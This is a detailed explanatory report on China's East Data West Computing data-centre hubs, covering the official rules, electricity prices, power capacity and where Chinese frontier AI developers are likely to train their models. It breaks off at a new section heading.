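# China's East Data West Computing hubs and where frontier AI models are trained

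## The eight hubs and the question of where models are trained

East Data West Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is the Chinese government's plan to steer data centre construction to eight regions and to move suitable computing work from the crowded east into the interior. The government launched it in full on 17 February 2022 with a notice to begin building, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Officials liken it to older schemes that carry water from south to north, and gas and electricity from west to east. Under this plan, inland data centres store and process data that people and companies on the coast produce.

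Four agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, proposed a national system of data centres at the end of 2020 and named the eight regions, or hubs, in May 2021. The NDRC announced the four interior hubs in December 2021 and the other four in February 2022, as Smolaks (2022) reports in *China’s Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters*. Guizhou, a poor province in the southwest, had by then been trying to attract data centres for most of a decade, and Stokols (2025) traces the national plan back to that campaign in *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*. The planners had cloud storage, telemedicine and factory software in mind, as ChatGPT did not appear until nine months after the February announcement.

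They were trying to fix a mismatch. In 2022 about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a sceptical essay by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Both figures are rough. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *The “Eastern Data and Western Computing” Initiative in China*, put 65% of data centres in the eastern provinces, but this doesn't measure the share of computing, because a large data centre can hold many times as much as a small one. The 70% probably refers to available wind and sunlight rather than electricity generated, since *共铸国云 智领未来丨绿色低碳,“东数西算”实践者* (2023), from China Telecom's cloud business, 天翼云, credits the west with over 70% of the country's renewable *resources*. Still, nobody disputes that most of the computing is in the east and most of the renewable energy is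 in the west. The east has 11% of China's land, 43% of its people and 55% of its output, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, and data centres there compete with other users for land and power.

Chinese data centres used 64.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2012 and 204.5 billion in 2020, or 2.7% of national consumption, according to 环球网's *加快打造全国算力“一张网”*, a *People's Daily* report on the launch. Eastern provinces were running short of the energy quotas that new data centres need. Western provinces had energy to spare, but poor network connections and high charges for sending data between provinces kept computing work away. Jin (2022) reports in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* that an NDRC official said large-scale data-centre construction in the east could not continue. The hubs were also meant to promote development inland, where officials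 expected related industries to follow the data centres. CFR's *China’s Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities* was somewhat doubtful, since technology firms would probably rather process data near their customers on the coast.

### Eight hubs, ten clusters

Each hub is a whole region in which planners marked out one or two *clusters*, smaller areas where they want the large data centres to go. The May 2021 document, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, allows up to two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial borders and one in a hub that is a single province. The starting areas below come from *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a Tsinghua University index of how efficiently the hubs use energy. Distances are rounded and measured in a straight line to the nearest of Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

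| Hub | Cluster | Starting areas | Nearest eastern metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai, Xuanhua, Zhangbei | Beijing, 90 to 200 km |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone | Qingpu (in Shanghai), Wujiang (Suzhou), Jiashan (Jiaxing) | Shanghai, from inside the city to 80 km |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Two districts of Wuhu, and Wuwei | Hangzhou, 200 km |
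| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Shaoguan high-tech zone | Guangzhou, 200 km |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Two districts of Chengdu, and Jianyang | Guangzhou, 1,200 km |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Three areas of Chongqing | Guangzhou, 1,000 km |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an New Area, near Guiyang | Guangzhou, 800 km |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area, near Hohhot; Jining, in Ulanqab | Beijing, 400 km (Horinger) or 300 km (Ulanqab) |
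| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng district | Beijing, 900 km |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Zhongwei's western cloud base | Beijing, 1,000 km |

Three of the eight hubs are in the east. Sources differ on how to classify the fourth, Chengdu-Chongqing. Jin counts it as western, as does Huld in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, which gives three hubs in the east and five in the west. That is geographically correct, but the hub surrounds two cities with more than 50 million people between them, and the 2021 document groups it with the three eastern hubs as a place with many users and strong local demand. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) makes the same split. The official grouping is more useful for the question of where companies train models. It separates the four metropolitan hubs from the four western ones (Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia), to which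 the planners assigned work that can tolerate delays, such as backup and offline analysis.

A data centre "in a hub" may be far from the remote west. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* points out that Huailai lies just across the municipal border from Beijing and that Qingpu is a district of Shanghai. Irene and Nick suggest that an honest slogan would be "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute". The western sites also vary in how remote they are. Ulanqab, in the Horinger cluster, is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train. Qingyang is 255 km by land from Xi'an, about an hour by train according to 杨 and 何 (2022), in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, but China's leading AI companies are not in Xi'an. Zhongwei is on the edge of the Tengger Desert.

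The map also includes places where cheap power and a cool climate had already drawn companies to build data centres. China Telecom started on one south of Hohhot in 2011, and Alibaba opened one in Zhangbei in 2016, five years before the government designated Zhangjiakou. Finding frontier training in Zhangjiakou or Horinger would therefore not by itself prove that the plan put it there.

### Training, inference and the machines that do them

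A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, along with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Most of the world's data centres were built for ordinary work such as serving web pages, processing payments and storing video, so a province can have many data centres but very few AI chips. An AI chip cluster is a set of thousands of specialised processors joined by very fast links so that they can work on a single problem. (The plan uses "cluster" differently, to mean an area of land.) Chinese officials call a data centre built around AI chips an "intelligent computing centre".

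What the chips do matters as much as how many there are. In *pre-training*, a new model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each batch, the software compares the predictions with what actually came next and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make its next predictions slightly better. All the chips need the same updated numbers before they can continue, and these updates happen every few seconds for weeks or months. Developers therefore usually want the chips for one run in one place, or in a few places with exceptionally good connections between them.

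*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. The model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which chips can do fairly independently of one another, so this stage is easier to spread across several sites. Frontier training, which produces a company's most capable models, includes both stages.

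*Inference* means running a finished model to answer users. A company can copy the model to as many sites as it likes, including sites close to its customers.

People often confuse the last of these with the first two. Hanso writes that the plan's computing power supports DeepSeek's "training and inference" and links the company to the Wuhu cluster. The evidence for the link is a notice from Wuhu's data bureau that a DeepSeek model had gone live there, which is deployment. Hanso also reports that Qingyang's city government runs a copy of a DeepSeek model for its own services. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so both cities could have deployed them without helping to make them.

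### How to measure a site

The measures in common use start from different things: the chips, the electricity or the calculations.

An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of AI computing capacity equal to the rated computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. A common unit is necessary because Chinese companies own a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips, but this one leaves out other differences between chips, such as memory. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet it has ample memory and does better at inference than that fraction suggests.

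*IT power* is the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Zhang and colleagues put China's average at 1.49. According to 李 and colleagues, one of Alibaba's data centres at Zhangbei has 37 megawatts of IT power and a PUE below 1.2, so the whole site should draw at most about 44 megawatts. A server with eight H100s needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so the site could run some 30,000 of these chips if Alibaba installed nothing else. This is only an upper limit, since the same 37 megawatts could equally run ordinary cloud servers. Official statistics also count *standard racks*, cabinets with a nominal 2.5 kilowatts each, but these counts don't show which kind of server is installed either.

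An *exaflop* is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. How many chips that takes depends on numerical precision, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, while older scientific and official measures often use 32. An H100 performs at just under one petaflop at 16 bits and about 0.067 at 32, so an exaflop takes about 1,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 15,000 at 32.

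Official figures often omit the numerical precision at which computing power is measured. *“东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成* (王, 2025) reports National Data Administration figures showing that the eight hubs together had 215.5 exaflops in the first quarter of 2025, 80.8% of it AI computing. That AI share is about 174 exaflops, equivalent to some 174,000 H100s if measured at 16 bits. At 32 bits it would be equivalent to 2.6 million, which is very hard to believe for a country under chip export controls. Targets are also easy to compare wrongly when the precision is missing. The official plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a national target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, while Ningxia's government wants 800 in Zhongwei alone by 2027. Hanso takes the national target to be at 32 bits and the Zhongwei target to be at 16, and still thinks the Zhongwei target looks unfeasible.

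### Who trains the models, and three questions about where

China's main frontier developers have their headquarters in four cities:

- Hangzhou: DeepSeek, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models.
- Beijing: ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.
- Shenzhen: Tencent, the company behind WeChat.
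- Shanghai: MiniMax.

All four are in metropolitan hubs rather than western ones, since the Yangtze River Delta hub includes both Hangzhou and Shanghai, and the Guangdong hub includes Shenzhen. Whether Chinese companies train in the hubs is therefore a poor question, because a company that trained its models in its home city would count as a yes even though the plan had not moved any training.

The question of where a model is trained is better split into three: whether training happens in any hub, whether it happens in a western hub, and whether it happens near the developer's staff, for example close enough for an engineer to visit and return the same day. The answers can differ, as some invented cases show. None of these cases is a claim about where a real company trains.

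| Invented case | In any hub? | In a western hub? | Near its staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing company, Huailai | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beijing company, Ulanqab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing company, Datong in Shanxi | No | No | Yes |
| Hangzhou company, Zhangbei | Yes | No | No, 1,300 km |
| Hangzhou company, Qingyang | Yes | Yes | No, 1,300 km |

The table includes Datong because Shanxi province has no hub, although its climate and distance from Beijing are similar to those of neighbouring provinces that have one. Chindata, a data centre operator that earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, has built a very large site in Datong, according to Sinocities. A Beijing company that trained in Ulanqab would be both following the plan and staying close to home, so its choice would not show which of the two mattered to the company. "Near" is also imprecise for companies with offices in several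 cities, which the largest of these companies have.

Stokols argues that training should suit distant sites with plenty of power because no user is waiting for a response. Irene and Nick counter that electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost, and that most of the people who can run one live in the east.

Where China trains its frontier models also matters to people outside the country. Analysts who estimate the risk of conflict over AI want to know whether that training depends on a handful of sites or on many. If governments ever agree to limit large training runs, inspectors will need to know which buildings could hold one, and a count of hubs or provinces will not show that. Most immediately, officials who enforce the US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, want to know where such chips end up. In 2024, a data centre executive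 in Beijing told Stokols that his firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, and that it was probably being used to train AI models on restricted Nvidia chips. The executive is a single unnamed source and was not certain, but his account is some evidence of training in one of the most remote hubs.

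## What the official rules ask of training work

The plan that created the hubs doesn't mention training AI models. Four agencies adopted it on 24 May 2021 and published it two days later, as 劉 (2021) notes in a briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho. The plan sorts computing work by how quickly the results are needed. Data centres inside cities keep the most urgent work, such as high-frequency trading, virtual reality and connected cars, with a one-way network delay of no more than 10 milliseconds in principle. Clusters have a looser limit of 20 milliseconds and are meant for telemedicine, video calls, finance and AI inference. The clusters in the four western hubs should give priority to back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, which don't need quick results.

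The planners didn't put training in that last group, though it would fit best there. Officials do recognise training as a kind of work. An official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines an intelligent computing centre as a place for developing, training and running AI models, and doesn't tie such centres to any region.

A 20-millisecond latency limit also gives a company almost no reason to prefer Zhangjiakou to Zhongwei. Light in optical fibre covers about 4,000 km in that time, and the industry ministry reported that one-way delays between the hubs were already below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022, according to 环球网's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). Getting the signal from the user to the main network adds a little delay.

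### How training entered the documents

The approvals of February 2022 kept the same division, though data centres in the metropolitan hubs were to move gradually out of the big cities, according to China Daily (2022). The NDRC also suggested, in Huld's summary, that Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei send its data to Inner Mongolia and Gansu, the Yangtze River Delta to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the Guangdong hub to Guizhou. If training followed these routes, DeepSeek and Alibaba would train in Gansu or around Chengdu and Chongqing, and ByteDance in Inner Mongolia or Gansu.

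By 2023 Chinese companies were racing to build large language models, and the government wanted more AI chips. The industry ministry (MIIT) called for more computing designed for AI in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. That December five agencies issued the main follow-up to the hub plan, a set of implementation opinions with targets for the hubs' share of new computing and for the network that would connect the hubs. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) summarises these opinions.

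In July 2024 the NDRC and other agencies published *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centres. It supports moving "non-real-time" computing facilities to the western hubs. A separate passage calls for intelligent computing centres to be built in an orderly way and concentrated, but it doesn't direct them to the west. Like the 2021 plan, the 2024 plan never mentions model training.

In its June 2024 opinions on the Horinger cluster, Inner Mongolia's government did name "east data, west training" (东数西训) as a use to develop, alongside storage and general computing. It also named Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong area and the three northeastern provinces as places to look for customers. This is good evidence that a western hub wanted training work. But Inner Mongolia was selling computing, so we can't infer much from this about what buyers in Hangzhou or Beijing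 would do.

Officials in the eastern cities wanted AI computing too. *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）*, Beijing's data-centre plan, directed officials to close outdated data centres, build new ones for AI, and make the city an AI computing hub by 2023. Shanghai tried to keep its total data-centre capacity to the minimum necessary, but its Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization prioritised computing over storage within that limit.

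Shanghai's conditions for new projects favoured high-revenue work. In its 2022 call for proposals, the commission required each project to have at least 18 megawatts of rack power, enough to run about 14,000 H100s. It also required at least 200,000 yuan in revenue and 10,000 yuan in tax per kilowatt each year, so the smallest eligible project would have to produce or support 3.6 billion yuan of annual revenue. A data centre used for backup storage would struggle to do that, while a leading AI company might manage it, so the rules in the east do much more to push out storage than training.

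### The targets and what counts towards them

| Date | Document | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Hub plan | One-way latency within 20 ms for clusters and 10 ms for city data centres |
| February 2022 | Approvals of the metropolitan hubs | At least 65% of racks in use; PUE below 1.25 |
| December 2023 | Implementation opinions | Over 60% of new computing in the hubs by the end of 2025; at least 80% green power |
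| July 2024 | Green data-centre plan | The same 60%; over 80% green power at new data centres in hubs; PUE of at most 1.2 in hubs and 1.25 at other large new sites; at least 60% of racks in use nationally, all by the end of 2025 |

The 60% target does less to move computing west than it appears to. The 2024 plan calls for 60% of the country's new computing to be in the "hub regions", which on a plain reading include Beijing, Shanghai and the other metropolitan hubs. The country could therefore meet the target without installing another chip in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia or Inner Mongolia.

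The same plan calls the hub layout a "rigid constraint" but says only that large new data centres "should give priority" to the clusters. The 2021 plan is even less strict, qualifying most of its location rules with "in principle". A company with a good reason to build elsewhere could probably do so under this wording.

Green power should favour the west more clearly. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reports the 80% green power figure from the December 2023 opinions, and the 2024 plan repeats it for new data centres in the hubs. Shanghai had asked for only 10% in its 2022 call. However, the 2024 plan also encourages data centres to raise their renewable share by trading green power and certificates, so a company may be able to reach 80% through purchases, without moving near a wind farm.

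Huld describes the 65% use target as "availability", but it is almost certainly the rack-use rate (上架率), which the official glossary defines as racks in use divided by all racks. This measures how full the buildings are, and AI chips in a rack that counts as used may still sit idle for half the day. Under the 2024 plan, a city should in principle not plan any more large data centres if fewer than half of the racks are in use in those that have been running for at least a year. That rule could stop a western city from building halls in the hope that AI companies will come.

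### Where the clusters begin and end

The Inner Mongolia cluster includes Ulanqab's main data-centre park but not the whole city. A December 2022 notice from Inner Mongolia's government defines the cluster as Horinger New Area plus the Jining Big Data Industrial Park, which is in Ulanqab's urban district. The June 2024 opinions use the same definition.

This boundary matters for some buildings. The Chinese government's list of green data centres, *2023年度国家绿色数据中心名单*, includes one that Alibaba runs at its Ulanqab base in Qianqi (Front Banner), a county-level area next to Jining that the cluster's definition doesn't name. Looser descriptions of the cluster would probably include the building. China Daily (2026) says the cluster includes the major parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab and has 291,000 of the region's 315,000 petaflops, or 92%.

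Huawei also has a large data centre in Ulanqab. 环球网 reported in 2022 that it was inside the Inner Mongolia hub, which covers the whole region. The report's list of intended uses covered rendering, supercomputing, offline data, storage and video conversion, but not model training.

Zhangbei is one of the three starting areas of the Zhangjiakou cluster, but much of the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub lies outside that cluster. Huawei closely coordinates its Ulanqab site with its computing in Beijing and Langfang, a Hebei city between Beijing and Tianjin. Computing in either city counts towards the hub's share of new capacity, although neither city is in the cluster.

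### What binds a private developer

ByteDance and Alibaba are private companies, and none of these documents requires them to train a model in a particular place. The rules affect them when they, or the firms that build data centers for them, need land and electricity.

Energy review is the strongest control because it applies to large data centres whoever owns them. Officials check a project's efficiency and its plan for renewable power, and under the 2024 plan they must punish companies that build in breach of the rules. Energy quotas are a similar control, and the 2021 plan promises help with them to qualifying projects inside the clusters. This was a real advantage when eastern provinces were running short of quota. Shanghai still had some to allocate, and in a 2021 notice on energy quotas its economic commission approved a list of named projects, several of them with 3,000 racks and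 18 megawatts each.

The central government can also favour individual AI projects. Under the 2024 plan, local officials are to speed up energy reviews and secure electricity for intelligent computing centres that belong to a national layout for AI. These projects have to fit the planning rules, but this part of the plan doesn't require them to be in the west, so a large training centre near Shanghai could in theory qualify.

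Inner Mongolia relies more on rewards. Under its June 2024 opinions, data centres with 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle be in the Horinger cluster, and officials enforce this through "window guidance", meaning informal instructions to companies. Developers that build in the cluster can expect cheap electricity, at least 80% of it green, while those that build elsewhere in the region lose their claim to official support. A project in the cluster that costs more than 10 billion yuan and exceeds 10,000 petaflops can also get an allocation of new wind or solar capacity. The computing threshold is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s if measured at 16-bit precision, so this reward is clearly aimed at AI centres large enough for serious training.

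The cash subsidies are much too small to sway a frontier developer. Inner Mongolia refunds 30% of what a customer spends on computing through the cluster's trading platform, up to 2 million yuan a year. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the whole industry, including 50 million in computing vouchers and 20 million in vouchers for AI models (廉, 2026). It has also set up a separate 3 billion yuan investment fund. The annual budget is about 1% of the cost of a 10 billion yuan centre. Vouchers may help a university or a start-up rent some chips.

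Cheap electricity is worth more, but local governments can't promise it freely. In July 2024, a month after Inner Mongolia pledged to keep its prices low, the national plan required provinces to abolish their own discounts for energy-intensive industries. Inner Mongolia's promise may have survived, because the region had worded it to fit national and regional policy. The published text of the region's opinions, which is marked as abridged, doesn't make the low price conditional on using Chinese-made chips.

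Private companies have responded to these terms. In 2024 planners in Horinger New Area approved the design of a data centre for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). The first phase has four data-centre buildings, its own substation and 100 megawatts of rack power, which could power up to 80,000 H100s if ByteDance installed nothing else.

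The approval is strong evidence that ByteDance, a frontier developer, intended to build in a western hub, and it shows roughly how much electricity the site could use. It can't show which chips ByteDance would install or whether it would use them to train its next model, serve its existing ones or recommend videos. All planning documents have this limit, because they show where the government permits and rewards construction, and a company doesn't have to tell a planning committee where it trained a model.

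### State firms and local governments

The state owns China's big telecom operators and can direct their investment, so they have less freedom to ignore the hub plan. In *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (2022), China Telecom's cloud business reported that its layout closely matched the hubs. It used Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for storage and offline analysis, and the four metropolitan hubs for video and online shopping. But the company had settled this layout in 2020, before the government named the hubs, and it grouped Gansu and Ningxia with the ordinary provinces.

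Local governments have their own reasons to take part. In *Oceans of data lift all boats*, Groenewegen-Lau describes how Zhongwei moved farmers off their land for a data-centre park, part of a plan to raise Ningxia's capacity from 30,000 racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025. In *« Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest »*, Opalinski (2026) interprets the scheme as regional policy and finds tension between central planning and local strategies, which the official language of harmonious development tends to hide.

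Some eastern officials have followed the official plan closely. An investment company owned by Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has put 6,600 petaflops of computing in Gui'an and set up a fast connection to it, according to Longgang District government's *区政务和数据局关于报送第20260064号提案答复意见的函*. It is now considering a similar link with Shaoguan, a cluster closer to Shenzhen. The computing is for local AI firms to rent, and there is too little of it to put Longgang among the frontier developers.

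Chongqing is in one of the eight hubs, but its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips in Xinjiang, a region in the far northwest that isn't a hub. The city wants these clusters to be cheap "token factories" (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). The phrase suggests inference, which the 2021 plan had put close to users, whereas Xinjiang is some 2,000 km from Chongqing.

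### The national network and Ding Xuexiang's tour

Since December 2023 the government has presented the hubs as parts of a national unified computing network, intended to let customers anywhere find and rent spare computing, much as a factory draws electricity from the grid without choosing a power station. *算力互联互通行动计划*, the industry ministry's 2025 plan for linking computing resources, calls for common standards and trading platforms by 2026 and for standardised links between public computing resources across the country by 2028. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* describes one national node, plus regional and industry nodes where suppliers register their computing and customers buy it.

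The network is mostly a marketplace for computing capacity. The 2025 plan covers "public" computing, which seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, and it relies mainly on market forces. A company that trains on its own chips would have little reason to use the network. Smaller developers might use it if they could rent enough chips in one place.

In mid-May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to promote the network. China Daily reports that he called for stronger central planning and for intensive, efficient use of computing, and that he visited a telecom company's site in Hohhot on 17 May. CCTV+'s *China-Vice Premier/Computing Network* (2026) lists footage of him at a Centrin Data computing centre in Ulanqab, with a screen about a project that combines power generation, the grid, electricity users and storage. Of the four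 western hubs, he visited only Inner Mongolia, the one nearest Beijing.

Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and projects already in operation account for 7.46% of that, or about 55 billion yuan, according to *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) by the research firm Trivium China. Trivium puts the region's existing AI computing at 277 exaflops, about 17% of the national total and roughly as much as xAI's Colossus 1 campus in Memphis. China Daily gives 297 exaflops but a smaller share, about one-seventh. Inner Mongolia's computing is divided among many sites and owners, so no single developer has computing there on the scale of Colossus 1.

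Trivium infers that Inner Mongolia is planning a more than tenfold expansion. This would follow if the new money bought computing at the same rate as the old and the region built everything on its list, which is far from certain. The central government has repeatedly warned local officials against wasteful construction. The source of the chips is also unclear. Ding wanted Chinese hardware and software to go from usable to easy to use, and Trivium doesn't think the plan assumes access to Nvidia's products. If Trivium is right, the amount of training Inner Mongolia could host will depend heavily on how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make.

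## What cost, latency and staffing predict

The official rules leave a private developer fairly free to choose where to train its models, so business considerations should matter a good deal. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to build a 100-megawatt training centre and could get a permit in any province. The obvious reason to build in the west is cheap power, but estimates of how much this matters vary widely.

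### What cheap electricity is worth

According to Irene and Nick, China's planning agency, the NDRC, justified the hub plan by arguing that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. They contrast this with an estimate from their colleague Aqib Zakaria, who puts electricity at about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* shows that both figures can be right, using calculations for a Chinese data centre filled with either Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems or Nvidia's H200 chips.

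| Cost over three years | With Huawei systems | With Nvidia H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $350 million | $350 million |
| Staff | $33 million | $33 million |
| Electricity as a share of running costs | 91% | 91% |
| Electricity as a share of all costs | 5% | 2% |

Operating costs exclude the building and chips, which the company pays for upfront. Electricity is nearly all of what remains, so the NDRC's 70% is, if anything, low for an AI data centre. The 5% figure depends on assumptions, including that the site draws 60% of its full power on average and that chips last three years. At 80% of full power, which ChinaTalk considers typical of training, electricity would be nearly 7% of the total cost. At 60%, but with chips lasting six years, it would be about 10%.

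The planners were also thinking of a different sort of data centre. Wang (2022) reports in *China embarks on big data's journey to the west* that a China Mobile manager that year put electricity at over half of total cost, including construction. This is plausible for an operator whose customers bring their own servers, because the operator doesn't have to buy the chips, which are the largest cost of an AI centre. On ChinaTalk's figures, a data centre costs $6 million per megawatt to build and about $0.5 million per megawatt a year to power at full load, so total spending on electricity would exceed the construction cost after 11 or 12 years.

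How much a developer could save on electricity depends on local prices. An employee at the Ulanqab data centre of UCloud, a Shanghai-based cloud company, put the price there at about 0.32 yuan ($0.048) per kilowatt-hour, according to *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026). Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives a low of about 0.35 yuan for the same city. In Zhongwei, new solar and wind farms should bring the price down to 0.36 yuan, about 20% below the local average, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han). *The Endgame of Computing Power Is Electricity* (Zhao, Qin and Fan, 2025) gives the lowest figure, with local governments charging as little as 0.26 yuan. Elsewhere data centres pay over 0.6 yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants' Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025).

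A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which gives these annual bills:

| Price per kWh | Where | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 yuan | Lowest local offer | 228 million yuan |
| 0.32 yuan | Ulanqab | 280 million yuan |
| 0.36 yuan | Zhongwei, with the new solar and wind farms | 315 million yuan |
| 0.40 yuan | Average industrial price in ChinaTalk's sums | 350 million yuan |
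| 0.64 yuan | Twice the Ulanqab price | 561 million yuan |

Moving from a place that charges 0.64 yuan per kilowatt-hour to Ulanqab would therefore save about 280 million yuan a year, or $42 million. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one campus in the city has 221 megawatts of IT power and cost $8.4 billion. That is $38 million per megawatt, or $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts, so the annual saving is about 1% of the capital cost of the chips and buildings. ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei hardware imply less than half that capital cost per megawatt, which would make the saving 2.6%. Moving from a place that charges the average industrial price would save only 70 million yuan a year.

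Between two otherwise equal sites, a company would probably choose the cheaper one to save the $42 million. But a small drop in chip use would cancel that saving. If construction accounts for $0.6 billion of the $3.8 billion, the other $3.2 billion is mostly for chips, which lose their value over three years, or about $1.07 billion a year. If the chips sat idle for four percentage points more of the time, the company would waste about as much money as the cheap electricity saves.

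Price also gives the company little reason to go beyond Inner Mongolia. Zhongwei is more than three times as far from Beijing as Ulanqab, and its power costs slightly more.

An academic study by Zhang, Li and Wang, *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*, is more pessimistic about the west. It modelled moving half the computing work from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, Shanghai to Sichuan, and Guangzhou to Guizhou. None of the routes paid for itself, even with electricity discounts, which reach 50% or more in some regions. However, the model included the cost of building a second set of data centres for each route, when the eastern ones already existed. A company that needs a new training centre has to pay for construction wherever it builds, so the result is a stronger argument against moving existing work to the west than against training new models there.

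By the same model's estimates, a cold climate saves surprisingly little electricity. Cooling takes electricity equal to about 12% of the heat removed in Beijing and about 11% in Inner Mongolia. Moving from Guangzhou to Guizhou saves more, about three percentage points, but cooling takes slightly more electricity in Sichuan than in Shanghai.

Subsidies make the west cheaper for some companies. In late 2025 local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that used Chinese chips, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces offering the cuts. Halving the Ulanqab price would save our imagined company another 140 million yuan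 a year, but part of that would only offset the extra electricity that Chinese chips use. The company also couldn't rely on the subsidy lasting as long as the building. Caixin reports that Inner Mongolia withdrew an earlier subsidy in 2022 to comply with central government orders.

### When power, land and permits run out

A shortage of electricity causes problems for a data centre however small electricity's share of the cost (Sina Finance, carried by Zhitong Finance, 2026). The Sina Finance item was a response to a chart, widely shared in China in March 2026, that put electricity at 5% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Some readers took the chart to mean that cheap power gave China little advantage in AI. On the figures above, every month that a 100-megawatt centre's chips wait for a power connection wastes about $89 million, more than two years of savings from cheap electricity.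 A careful company would avoid this waste by buying the chips later, but that would delay its next model.

Long waits for power are quite possible, because a large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build, according to Zhao, Fan and Han. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular place at a particular time. They don't expect a national shortage, because even fast growth in AI would add only about 1% a year to China's electricity use.

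Land and power are expensive in Beijing and Shanghai, and both cities have reportedly capped water use at specific facilities, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), which studies data centres. In its 2022 call for projects, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization made district governments responsible for the energy use of any project they recommended, and counted that energy use towards the districts' conservation targets. A district might therefore turn down a training centre even if the developer were willing to pay a high price for electricity.

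But some places in the east can still add power. Electricity use in Lingang, a special development area in Shanghai, rose by nearly 30% in the first five months of 2026, mostly because of data centres, according to Caixin's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The local grid has doubled its high-voltage substations, and Lingang's AI computing should double by the end of the year.

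Grids at popular sites further inland are also strained. Data centres use nearly 30% of Zhangjiakou's electricity, and computing makes up 26% of Datong's grid load. Ulanqab seems to have more room. Xinhua reports that its computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use 9 billion in 2026. That would raise its average draw from about 490 megawatts to over 1,000, an increase equivalent to five of our imagined training centres.

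Chinese chips make large power connections more valuable. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre could provide nearly 130,000 petaflops of usable training speed with Huawei's systems, or nearly 250,000 with Nvidia's newer GB200s. A developer that can buy only Huawei hardware needs almost twice as much power to train at the same speed. Access to that much power is a better reason to build in Inner Mongolia than the price of its electricity.

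### How far a training run can be from its engineers

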